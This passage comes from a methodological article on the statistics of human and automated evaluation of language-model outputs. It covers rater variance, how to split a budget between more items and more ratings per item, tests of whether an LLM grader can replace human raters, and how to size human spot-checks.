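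Kishore calls the two kinds of uncertainty absolute and relative error. They parallel the absolute-agreement and consistency versions of the intraclass correlation, so absolute error also matters when researchers compare a score with another paper's results.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, showed how much the assignment of raters matters in practice. Professional translators gave nearly 140,000 ratings to segments, most of them single sentences, translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated each document, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by sampling from the ratings. They then calculated how often repeating a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems.

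System rankings were much more stable when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document than when translations were assigned to raters freely. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking. Adjusting each rater's scores to a common average and spread also helped, mostly in studies that had not assigned raters this way.

Like the raters in Song and colleagues' study, the translators agreed much more about whole systems than about single outputs. Riley and colleagues measured how closely pairs of raters agreed on the ranking of the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For English–Chinese, tau averaged 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all the documents that both raters had graded.

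### When raters prefer different systems

The 0.013 in the example depends on two assumptions: no rater favours a particular system, and neither system is relatively better on particular prompts. If one rater likes the first system's chatty style and another can't stand it, their preferences don't cancel. Statisticians call these effects interactions, and they add two terms:

variance of the difference = 2 × (prompt-by-system variance ÷ N + rater-by-system variance ÷ K + noise variance ÷ (N × K))

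Suppose that half of the item variance in the example (0.02) and a fifth of the severity variance (0.002) are specific to a system. The standard error of the difference is then 0.041, about three times as large, and the gap of 0.05 is no longer convincing. You can't detect this problem from grades for one system alone, because a rater who is strict with every system looks the same as one who dislikes that system.

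Like severity, rater-by-system variance doesn't shrink with more items, and it seems to be substantial. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated it from six sets of human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the scenario they considered typical of most of these datasets, the gap between two systems varied across crowdworkers with a standard deviation of 0.11. Severity had a standard deviation of only 0.01 there, although the estimates for individual datasets were zero in three and between 0.07 and 0.11 in the others.

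The most common design in the 2019 conference papers that Card and colleagues surveyed used three workers and 100 items. With their typical values, this design gives a standard error of the difference of about 0.07, and 86% of the variance comes from the workers' different preferences. In their simulations, a study of this size could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale.

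Anand found the same kind of disagreement in SummEval, an older collection of grades for 16 summarisation systems. The rater-by-system variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts, and 0.67 times for crowdworkers. Even with unlimited articles, the reliability of the systems' scores would therefore be at most 1 ÷ 1.34, or about 0.75, with one expert, and 0.60 with one crowdworker. With three experts, the limit rises to 0.90. These figures cover one quality on one task, and three experts are a small sample for estimating how much experts differ.

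Ignoring raters' preferences can also produce false differences between systems. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, fitted a statistical model to real grades of summaries and used it to generate artificial grades for systems of equal quality. A standard test at the 5% level should detect a false difference in 5% of such simulated studies. When the same three raters graded all 100 documents, the rate was about 40%. With 60 raters in total, it was still about 8%.

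Steen and Markert recommend either using a statistical model that includes each rater's severity and preferences or averaging the grades within each independent block before testing. Both methods account for the uncertainty, so they will often find no significant difference when a study is designed with too few raters.

### Choosing between outputs, and ranking close systems

Asking graders to pick the better of two outputs may reduce these interactions. Anand tested this with automated graders on answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. When the graders scored answers one at a time on a general 0-to-5 scale, their disagreements about the systems had about two thirds as much variance as the real differences between the systems. The disagreements almost disappeared when the graders instead chose between each system's answer and a fixed competitor's. Choosing between two outputs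 may also help human graders, as it did the attorneys in JudgmentBench.

However, the comparisons were biased by answer order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the advantage reached 25 points. Because the advantage varies between systems, it doesn't fully cancel even when they take turns going first, so an evaluation needs to present each pair in both orders.

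A large study of human preferences suggests that rankings stabilize before scores become precise. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026; a different Anand), more than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons of seven speech synthesis systems in Indian languages. About 100 raters reproduced the full study's ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. With that many raters, the 95% intervals around the systems' scores were still 21 points wide on average. The systems in second and third place finished only 5 points apart, so 100 raters could not have separated them.

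Rank correlations can hide errors in ordering closely matched systems, because they stay high if only neighbours change places. In Anand's study of automated graders, neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on the 0-to-5 scale. A single grader put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A study may therefore reliably rank a strong system above a weak one without showing which of the top two is better.

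### How many raters does one item need?

Some uses need reliable grades for individual items, for example when researchers check an automated grader answer by answer. More items don't help here. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the effect of adding raters. It is the reverse of the conversion from nine raters to one in Tiwari's study. If r is the reliability of one rater's grade, then:

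reliability of the mean of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.40, as in the example, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and it takes six raters to reach 0.80. These figures don't depend on the number of items.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used the formula to plan a study in which crowdworkers rated the creativity of drawings by language models. They wanted the average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the reliability of a single rater was 0.33, which would require seven raters per drawing. Because an estimate from such a small pilot is imprecise, they used the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, and hired 12.

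In the full study, agreement between single raters was only 0.25 (alpha), and the mean of 12 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.80. The formula gives 0.70 for seven raters, so the study would have missed its target if the number of raters had been based on the pilot's best estimate.

The formula also shows that agreement can be "significantly better than chance" and still leave the average score unreliable. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) used 200 dialogues with about five raters each, partly because this gives an 80% chance of detecting a single-rater reliability as low as 0.06. At 0.06, however, the mean of five raters has a reliability of only 0.24, so more than three quarters of the variance in the pooled labels would come from raters and noise.

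The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, so it does not account for biases they share, such as a tendency to trust confident text.

### Spending a fixed number of grades

Grades cost money, so researchers have to choose between grading more items and grading each item more times. The table shows several ways to allocate 600 grades for one system, assuming the same variances as before and an equal number of grades from each rater.

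| Raters in total | Ratings per item | Items | Grades per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1 | 600 | 200 | 0.059 |
| 12 | 12 | 50 | 50 | 0.041 |
| 12 | 3 | 200 | 50 | 0.033 |
| 12 | 1 | 600 | 50 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 1 | 600 | 10 | 0.018 |

The number of different raters matters much more than the number of ratings per item. For a given group of raters, one rating per item is best. The noise term depends only on the total number of grades, so rating a new item reduces noise as much as rating an old one again, and it also reduces the item term. The need to recruit and train every rater limits how many a study can use. Ten grades each would probably also be too few for raters to settle into a standard, judging by the teachers in Karpinska's study.

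Riley and colleagues confirmed this for rankings of translation systems. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that their raters were experienced professionals and that they studied rankings rather than absolute quality. Steen and Markert found the same for summaries. For the same number of judgments, giving each rater separate documents was at least as good as having several raters grade the same ones, and usually better.

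The table suggests that most of the benefit of adding workers comes from having more workers in total, rather than more per item. Card and colleagues appear to disagree, because they recommend more workers per item, but in their simulations every worker grades every item, so increasing the number per item also increases the total.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, got a different result because they tested whether a study could show which of two simulated models better predicted people's ratings, for example of how toxic a comment is. One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's prediction and the mean human rating of the same comment. For this measure, it was usually better to have more raters per item, even if that meant fewer items. Even with 1,000 items, a study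 needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to find a significant difference.

Suppose a comment's mean rating would be 0.50 if everyone rated it, and that model A predicts 0.50 and model B predicts 0.60. B's error is larger by 0.10. If the study has only one rating per comment, and single ratings scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 0.3, A's measured error averages about 0.24 and B's about 0.25, so the gap shrinks to about 0.01. With 25 raters per comment, the gap is about 0.05.

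Noise causes this problem because absolute errors are never negative, so a rating that is too high on one comment can't cancel one that is too low on another, as it would in a system's average grade. In this example, a study with one rating per comment would need almost 40 times as many comments, and about one and a half times as many ratings in total, to show the difference equally clearly.

Homan and colleagues also measured wins, the share of items on which one model came closer than the other. For this measure, more items and fewer raters worked better. They explain that small changes in an item's mean rating often leave the winner unchanged, so extra raters add less. The best way to divide the budget between items and raters therefore depends on what the study calculates from the grades.

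Their simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In real studies, the same person usually rates many items, and someone who is harsh about one comment is likely to be harsh about the next. Twenty ratings from one person therefore contain less information than twenty from different people. The same team's follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounts for this by tracking who gave each rating.

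They used real ratings and created a worse model by scrambling 30% of its responses. The table shows the smallest tested budget that was enough to detect the difference by mean absolute error, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Ratings | Raters tracked across items? | Total ratings needed | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | No | 1,000 | 40 |
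| Safety of chatbot conversations | Yes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity of online comments | No | 500 | 9 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Yes | 1,000 | 20 |

Tracking the raters increased the number of ratings needed per item in both datasets. The numbers are rough because Pandita and colleagues tested only a few values above ten and none above 100. With a measure that compared only the most common label for each toxic comment, one rating per item was best whether or not they tracked raters, but tracking them raised the total number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

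With 100 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a scrambled model in a simulation, but ten conversations are too few to represent the ways people use a chatbot. Conclusions about chatbots in general require more conversations, regardless of the simulation's results.

For the average grade of a system's open-ended outputs, Riley's advice fits best: many items, one rating each, and the same rater for every system's answer to a prompt. But if no two people grade the same item, nobody can calculate agreement. A small overlap solves this. If the 12 raters in the earlier example each gave 10 of their 50 grades to the same ten items, the study would still cover 490 items. Its standard error would rise only from 0.031 to 0.032, and the researchers would have a direct but rough estimate of how much their raters differ.

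## If humans disagree with each other, is an automated grader good enough?

Many researchers judge an automated grader by how much their human raters disagree. If the grader disagrees with the raters no more than they disagree with one another, the researchers conclude that it can replace them. Yu and colleagues reasoned this way about SKILL-MIX when they wrote that "human graders and machine graders have similar errors", and the argument is still common. On one criterion of a science benchmark, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between an automated grader and the experts, and 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. The researchers took this as support for using the automated graders on the whole benchmark.

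There is a good argument for accepting an automated grader that agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other. No grader can match noisy grades perfectly. Suppose a single rater's grades have a reliability of 0.40. Even a perfect grader, which always gave the average grade of unlimited raters, would correlate only √0.40, or about 0.63, with that rater's grades. To reach 0.90, it would have to predict the rater's lapses and moods. A story or a piece of advice also has no answer key to grade against, so it seems unfair to expect a machine to agree with the raters more than they agree with each other. Most researchers would also happily accept one more human rater of the same quality as the others.

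Disagreement among human raters limits how well an automated grader can agree with them, but that limit is higher than the raters' agreement with each other. Two raters with a reliability of 0.40 correlate at 0.40 with each other because both sets of grades are noisy. A perfect grader would correlate at 0.63 with either rater because only the rater's grades are noisy. An automated grader that only matches the raters' agreement with each other therefore has errors as large as a single rater's.

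### The SKILL-MIX figures again

Across the 35 points in the SKILL-MIX test, the standard deviation among the five human raters averaged 0.261. GPT-4's grades differed from the raters' mean by 0.257, and LLaMA-2's by 0.268. These figures are easier to interpret if we treat every point as pass or fail, although SKILL-MIX allows partial credit.

If four raters pass a point (1) and one fails it (0), the mean grade is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.40. The held-out rater baseline measures how far a typical rater is from the others by comparing each rater's grade with the mean of the other four. Each rater who passed the point is 0.25 from that mean and the dissenter is 1.00 from it, so the baseline is 0.40. An automated grader that gave the majority grade would be only 0.20 from the mean of all five.

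| How the raters split | Standard deviation | Held-out rater's average distance | Distance of a grader that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3–2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Different mixtures of these splits could produce the reported 0.261. If every disputed point split 4–1, the held-out baseline would be 0.26, and a grader that followed the majority would be 0.13 from the mean. If every disputed point split 3–2, the two figures would be 0.32 and 0.21. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 are therefore about where one more noisy rater would be, and further out than a grader that tracked the consensus. (Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by four instead of five, which lowers all these figures a little but leads to the same conclusion.)

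That is weak support for the automated graders. Yu and colleagues set the human grades aside because they varied too much, and an automated grader with errors of the same size isn't obviously an improvement.

A grader could even achieve this distance without reading the texts. If the raters awarded 74% of the points on average, a program that awarded every point would be 0.26 from their mean, about the same as GPT-4. The paper doesn't report the raters' average, but 74% is plausible, since GPT-4 wrote all five texts.

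Thirty-five points are also too few to tell whether the gap between 0.257 and 0.261 is more than chance. If the distances on individual points have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard error of about 0.04, ten times that gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the points come from only five texts and a rater who dislikes a text may mark it down on several points at once.

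The average also doesn't show what kind of errors the graders made. Differences in severity between raters partly cancel out, but the automated graders' leniency about whether a text made sense would raise scores throughout the benchmark. This matters particularly when SKILL-MIX counts texts with full marks, because one wrongly awarded point can be enough to get a text counted.

### Why pooled grades flatter an automated grader

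Many studies measure how well an automated grader agrees with the raters' pooled label (their mean, median or majority vote), then compare that with how well individual raters agree with each other. The pooled label is less noisy than any one rater's grade, so it is easier to match.

With a reliability of 0.40, the correlations would be as follows:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 0.40 |
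| One rater with the mean of five others | 0.55 |
| A perfect grader with one rater | 0.63 |
| A perfect grader with the mean of five raters | 0.88 |

An automated grader exactly as good as one human rater would have a correlation of 0.55 with the mean of five human raters. It would look better than human if compared with the 0.40 correlation between individual raters. The proper comparison is with another human rater whose scores are not included in the mean, and that rater would also have a correlation of 0.55 with it.

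In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, an automated grader agreed with the raters' average more closely than the raters agreed with one another. The researchers sensibly attributed this to averaging. Automated graders have a similar advantage in the science benchmark, which compares them with labels pooled from five experts but compares the experts with one another in pairs. Even so, the automated grader's kappa of 0.82 on whether answers were valid only equalled that of the pair of experts who agreed least.

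*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, made a fairer comparison. It measured the automated grader's agreement with each of six raters separately and found a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 between raters. The grader agreed with individual raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though the comparison covers only 90 responses.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

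Instead of looking at two coefficients and deciding whether they are close enough, researchers can run a formal test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that asks whether an automated grader represents a group of raters as well as one of its own members does. It works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well the left-out rater's grade matches the remaining raters' grades, and do the same for the automated grader. For categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same grade. For numerical grades, it depends on the distance from their grades.
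3. Give the automated grader credit for the item if it matches at least as well as the left-out rater, and give the rater credit if the rater matches at least as well as the grader. Both get credit for a tie.
4. Test whether the grader's share of credited items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a cost allowance.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

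The condition in the fourth step is:

grader's share > rater's share − cost allowance

The allowance exists because automated grades cost less than human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.10 for crowdworkers.

For example, suppose that over 100 items a rater is closer to the other raters on 20, the automated grader is closer on 14, and they tie on 66. Ties count for both, so the rater gets credit for 86% of the items and the grader for 80%. With an allowance of 0.20, the grader has to beat 66%. It does so by a statistically significant margin, so it "beats" the rater even though the rater was closer to the others more often. With an allowance of 0.10, the grader has to beat 76%, and 80% isn't significantly higher.

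The choice of allowance can decide the result. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, four models passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.30 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. The values the researchers suggest make the test most lenient when the raters are experts. That makes sense if the aim is to save money, but experts often grade things like medical advice, where mistakes are most serious. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if users of the test justify them, and list the consequences of mistakes among the considerations.

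The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, or 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.10. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With simple prompts, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets, but none passed on the summaries in SummEval or the chatbot conversations in MT-Bench. Adding four graded examples to the prompt let some models pass on SummEval.

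Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. When grading photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed for the colour criteria but did poorly on shape. A single passing result for a whole rubric can therefore hide criteria on which the grader fails.

A grader can do well on this test by giving most outputs the most common grade. On SummEval, the small model Mistral-v3 had the best average share of credited items, although its grades had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters'. It passed on one criterion, whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The raters had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for this, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. A program that gave every summary a 5 would have done well too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer grades, and researchers should do this whenever most outputs get a passing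 grade.

The test can also make a grader look better than it is if researchers try many versions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written answers, at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 criteria. But the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and across all criteria, only 42% of combinations passed. The 90 is best read as an upper limit, which is how the researchers treat it. Anyone who picks the best combination should test it again on new items, since some of the winners probably passed by chance.

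### Testing without a fixed panel

Calderon and colleagues' test compares the automated grader with individual people, so each person must grade enough items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to data in which different people grade different items. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the automated grade, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.60 among the humans, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56 with the automated grade included.

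They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Newer models can replace human graders on more tasks than older models could, but no model passed on four of the datasets, including one on persuasion.

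One dataset, of small photographs, had correct answers as well as human labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is evidence that the test picks out better graders, although identifying what a photograph shows is much easier than judging how good an essay is.

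The test works less well when raters barely agree. In simulations, a grader that chose labels at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, partly because the permitted loss grows with the raters' disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In their data, most of the collections in which people chose between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. On such data, a pass means only that the machine's grades are no worse than human grades that contain little information.

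### Splitting items by how much raters agree

One overall figure can also hide poor performance on clear cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond correlation* by grouping items by how many raters agreed. One of their datasets was MNLI, a natural language inference task with five raters per item. The table gives alpha among the raters, and between Claude 3 Sonnet's label and the raters' majority label.

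| Items | Share of items | Raters with one another | Automated labels with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model appears to be as good as the raters because an apparent advantage on disputed items made up for its missing some labels on which all five people agreed. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in grades of summaries. For coherence, Mistral Large's agreement with the raters' median was 0.49, close to the 0.55 among the raters. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts agreed, the model's agreement with the median was only 0.35.

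They also showed that the advantage on disputed items requires no skill. If two raters disagree on every yes/no question in a set, their agreement is zero. A coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with each rater about half the time, which is more often than they agree with each other.

Elangovan and colleagues also point out that humans and models tend to make different types of error. Agreement coefficients work well for human mistakes, which are often random and so show up as disagreement when someone else grades the item. Models tend to repeat their mistakes. In the MNLI test, Sonnet's repeated labels had an alpha of 0.96 with one another. They were just as consistent on the items where all five human raters agreed, even though some of the labels contradicted the raters.

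But the grouping also makes the raters look better on clear items than they are. They score 1.00 on unanimous items because the researchers put an item in that group only if all the raters agreed on it. Another person grading the same items would sometimes disagree with them too.

### A fairer baseline on disputed items

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* builds on this work and tries to separate real differences from those that the grouping creates. It uses three existing software-engineering benchmarks, each with individual human ratings:

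- 1,163 summaries of what a piece of code does, with three ratings each, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- 400 commit messages (the notes programmers write when they change code), with six ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters graded how well a message described what had changed and why.
- 124 short pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability from 1 to 5.

For each benchmark, the researchers took the automated grader that performed best in the original study (GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability) and measured its alpha with the median human grade. Then they held out each rater in turn and measured that person's alpha with the median grade from the other raters. Finally, they ran three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) with the original prompts.

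| What raters graded | Raters with one another | Held-out rater | Original automated grader | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
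| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

By the usual comparison, GPT-4 beats the raters at grading explanations of why a change was made (0.75 against 0.69), and Mistral Large beats them at grading readability (0.28 against 0.23). Both fall behind when compared with a held-out rater instead, although the readability gap isn't statistically significant. GPT-4 is only 0.03 short at grading explanations of why a change was made, so it is almost as good as another rater on that criterion, but GPT-4-turbo is 0.26 short at grading the content of Java summaries.

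The items were then sorted by how much the raters agreed. Raters disagreed strongly on only 3% to 12% of the summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language, but on 45% to 50% of the commit messages. On summaries where the raters disagreed about content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median grade was 0.41 to 0.45, while a held-out rater's was close to zero. Even with a held-out baseline, the model seemed far better than people.

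Most or all of this lead could come from how the researchers selected the summaries. A summary counts as disputed when its raters gave it very different grades, so each of those raters is likely to disagree with the others. The automated grader's scores played no part in the selection, so it isn't put at the same disadvantage. To measure this effect, the researchers set aside one of the three human ratings and called a summary disputed if the other two differed. The human whose rating was set aside led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, which is more than GPT-4-turbo's "superhuman" leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

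Each commit message had six raters, so the researchers could split the panel as another control. Three raters' grades determined which messages were disputed, and the other three's grades provided the comparison. They averaged the results over all 20 possible splits. On disputed explanations of why a change was made, GPT-4 had led by 0.24 in the usual comparison. The lead shrank to 0.06 against a held-out rater and to 0.03 with the split panel. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of their median, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

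They also checked whether the grouping caused the machines' poor results on clear items. When only the other five raters determined which commit messages were clear, the held-out rater's alpha on those messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. Elangovan and colleagues' main finding therefore holds here, though the gap between human and machine is smaller than when the human alpha was 1.00.

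The newer models did not consistently improve on the original graders. On each benchmark, they used a prompt that had worked best with an older model, and that older model had beaten several other graders on the same data. Both choices favour the original graders, so the newer models might do better with prompts of their own. Two systems that combine several model-based graders also gave mixed results. One, CodeVisionary, matched the held-out baseline on summary conciseness but did very badly on fluency.

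For researchers who need a single number, the study proposes human-ceiling agreement. It compares each automated grade with the individual human grades and asks how much closer the grader is than random guessing:

score = weighted sum of (random distance − grader's distance) ÷ weighted sum of (random distance − distance between raters)

A score of 0 means the automated grader does no better than guessing according to how often raters use each grade, and a score of 1 means it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. Each item is weighted by how much closer the raters are to one another than random guesses are to them. If three raters all give an item a 5 and each grade from 1 to 5 is equally common, the weight is 2. If they give it a 1, a 3 and a 5, they are further from one another than random guesses are from them, so the weight is 0.

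By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for why a change was made, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76. For the content of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 and Opus 0.59. The readability scores are nearly useless, because the raters agreed so little that even weak models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula also gives little or no weight to disputed items, so a model could be badly biased on them with little effect on its score. The researchers recommend reporting the score alongside results for each group and keeping human review for disputed items.

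### Interchangeable with the wrong people

All of these methods use the human raters as the standard. If an automated grader passes, researchers can use it in place of a rater without changing the grades much, but passing doesn't show that those grades measure the right quality.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example from SummEval, where three experts and five crowdworkers graded the same 1,600 summaries. An automated grader, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean grades and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' grades predicted the crowdworkers' grades no better than the model's did.

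The crowdworkers agreed with each other more than they would have by guessing. One crowdworker's grades had an average correlation of 0.62 with the mean of the other four, and the mean of all five had a reliability of about 0.83. But their grades depended partly on which news article was being summarised, and the system that wrote the summary accounted for only about 1% of the variance, no more than chance would produce. It accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' grades. An automated grader that imitated the crowdworkers perfectly could pass a replacement test and still be unable to tell a good summarisation system from a bad one.

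Narayanan doesn't establish why the groups differed or that the experts were right. The experts graded in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which probably made them agree more. But a study that compares systems can't use grades that don't vary between systems, even if those grades are reliable.

Automated graders can also agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with human judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated graders scoring how comprehensive a legal analysis was had an alpha of 0.41, while three human raters had an alpha of only 0.09. The automated graders' scores had correlations of between 0.16 and 0.33 with the mean human score. The researchers conclude that the models share a scoring pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the human scores were also very noisy. If 0.09 is the reliability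 of one rater, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the mean of three. The low correlations are as good a reason not to rely on the human raters as not to replace them with these models.

Researchers can get around this by changing the text in a way that should change its grade. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven automated graders this way, using small edits whose effect human annotators had confirmed. The graders that reliably kept their verdict when an edit preserved the meaning (scoring 0.945 out of 1) scored only 0.319 for changing their verdict when the meaning changed. In the same paper, models given only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader can therefore agree with people fairly often without responding to what a text means.

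A similar check would work for SKILL-MIX. Researchers could take texts that contain a complete modus ponens, delete the conclusion, and see whether the grader stops awarding the point. Raters wouldn't need to agree on the text's overall quality, because the correct grade follows from the definition of modus ponens.

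## When is a human spot-check informative?

Few researchers have the resources to have people grade every output, so many use an automated grader and add a human spot-check. A spot-check is informative if at least one plausible result would change what the researchers report. If they would publish the same scores whether the raters agreed with the automated grader on 12 of 20 texts or on all 20, the check is uninformative.

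A human spot-check is more informative if researchers decide beforehand what they would do with each possible result. They might drop a criterion if raters reject more than 10% of the points awarded for it, or withhold a ranking if the grader turns out to be more lenient with one system. These decisions determine which items they need to check, and how many.

### What a small sample can rule out

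If an automated grader is wrong on a share e of all items, a random sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a spot-check finds no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 14% for 20 items and about 3% for 100. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limit. A single error raises it considerably.

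| Items checked | Highest plausible error rate if raters find no errors | If they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Whether 14% is good enough depends on the claim. At k = 4, GPT-4 graded itself and earned full marks on 52 of 100 SKILL-MIX combinations, while GPT-3.5-turbo earned them on 8. If raters had checked 20 of GPT-4's 52 successes and found nothing wrong, up to 14% of the 52 might still be undeserved, which would lower GPT-4's score to about 45%. That is still far above 8%, so checking 20 items would be enough to show that generous self-grading does not explain the lead. If GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 48%, 20 items would be too few, because GPT-4's corrected score could be lower than that.

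The limits in the table assume that errors on different items are unrelated. Several rubric points on the same text often go wrong together, for example because the grader misunderstood the text. If raters check m points per text and errors within a text have a correlation of r, the sample is worth only this many independent points:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 35 points from five texts in the SKILL-MIX human test would be worth about 16.

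A low overall error rate also doesn't show that the grader is equally accurate for every system. To test that, researchers need to check outputs from each system and compare the error rates. If the grader is wrong on 5% of one system's items and 15% of another's, checking 100 items from each gives a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 4, just enough to detect the difference. With 20 items from each, the standard error is about 9 points. All five texts in the SKILL-MIX human test came from GPT-4, so the test could not have exposed LLaMA-2's bias toward its own model family when grading.

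### When the raters make mistakes too

So far, the arithmetic treats the raters as infallible. Suppose instead that a rater gives the correct pass/fail grade with probability h and the automated grader with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

| How often the rater is right (h) | Agreement with a perfect grader | Agreement with an 85% accurate grader | Items needed, relative to a perfect rater |
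|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 85% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 1.6 times as many |
| 75% | 75% | 67.5% | 4 times as many |
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 25 times as many |

If the human checker's accuracy is h, the gap in agreement rates between a perfect grader and a mediocre one shrinks in proportion to 2h − 1, so the sample needed to detect it grows by roughly 1 ÷ (2h − 1)². The required sample grows further because agreement rates closer to 50% vary more from sample to sample. With both effects included, measuring the accuracy of an 85% accurate grader with the same precision takes about 2.1 times as many items at h = 0.9 as with error-free human labels, and 6.9 times as many at h = 0.75.

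If researchers know h, they can turn the formula round and estimate the grader's accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − h)) ÷ (2h − 1)

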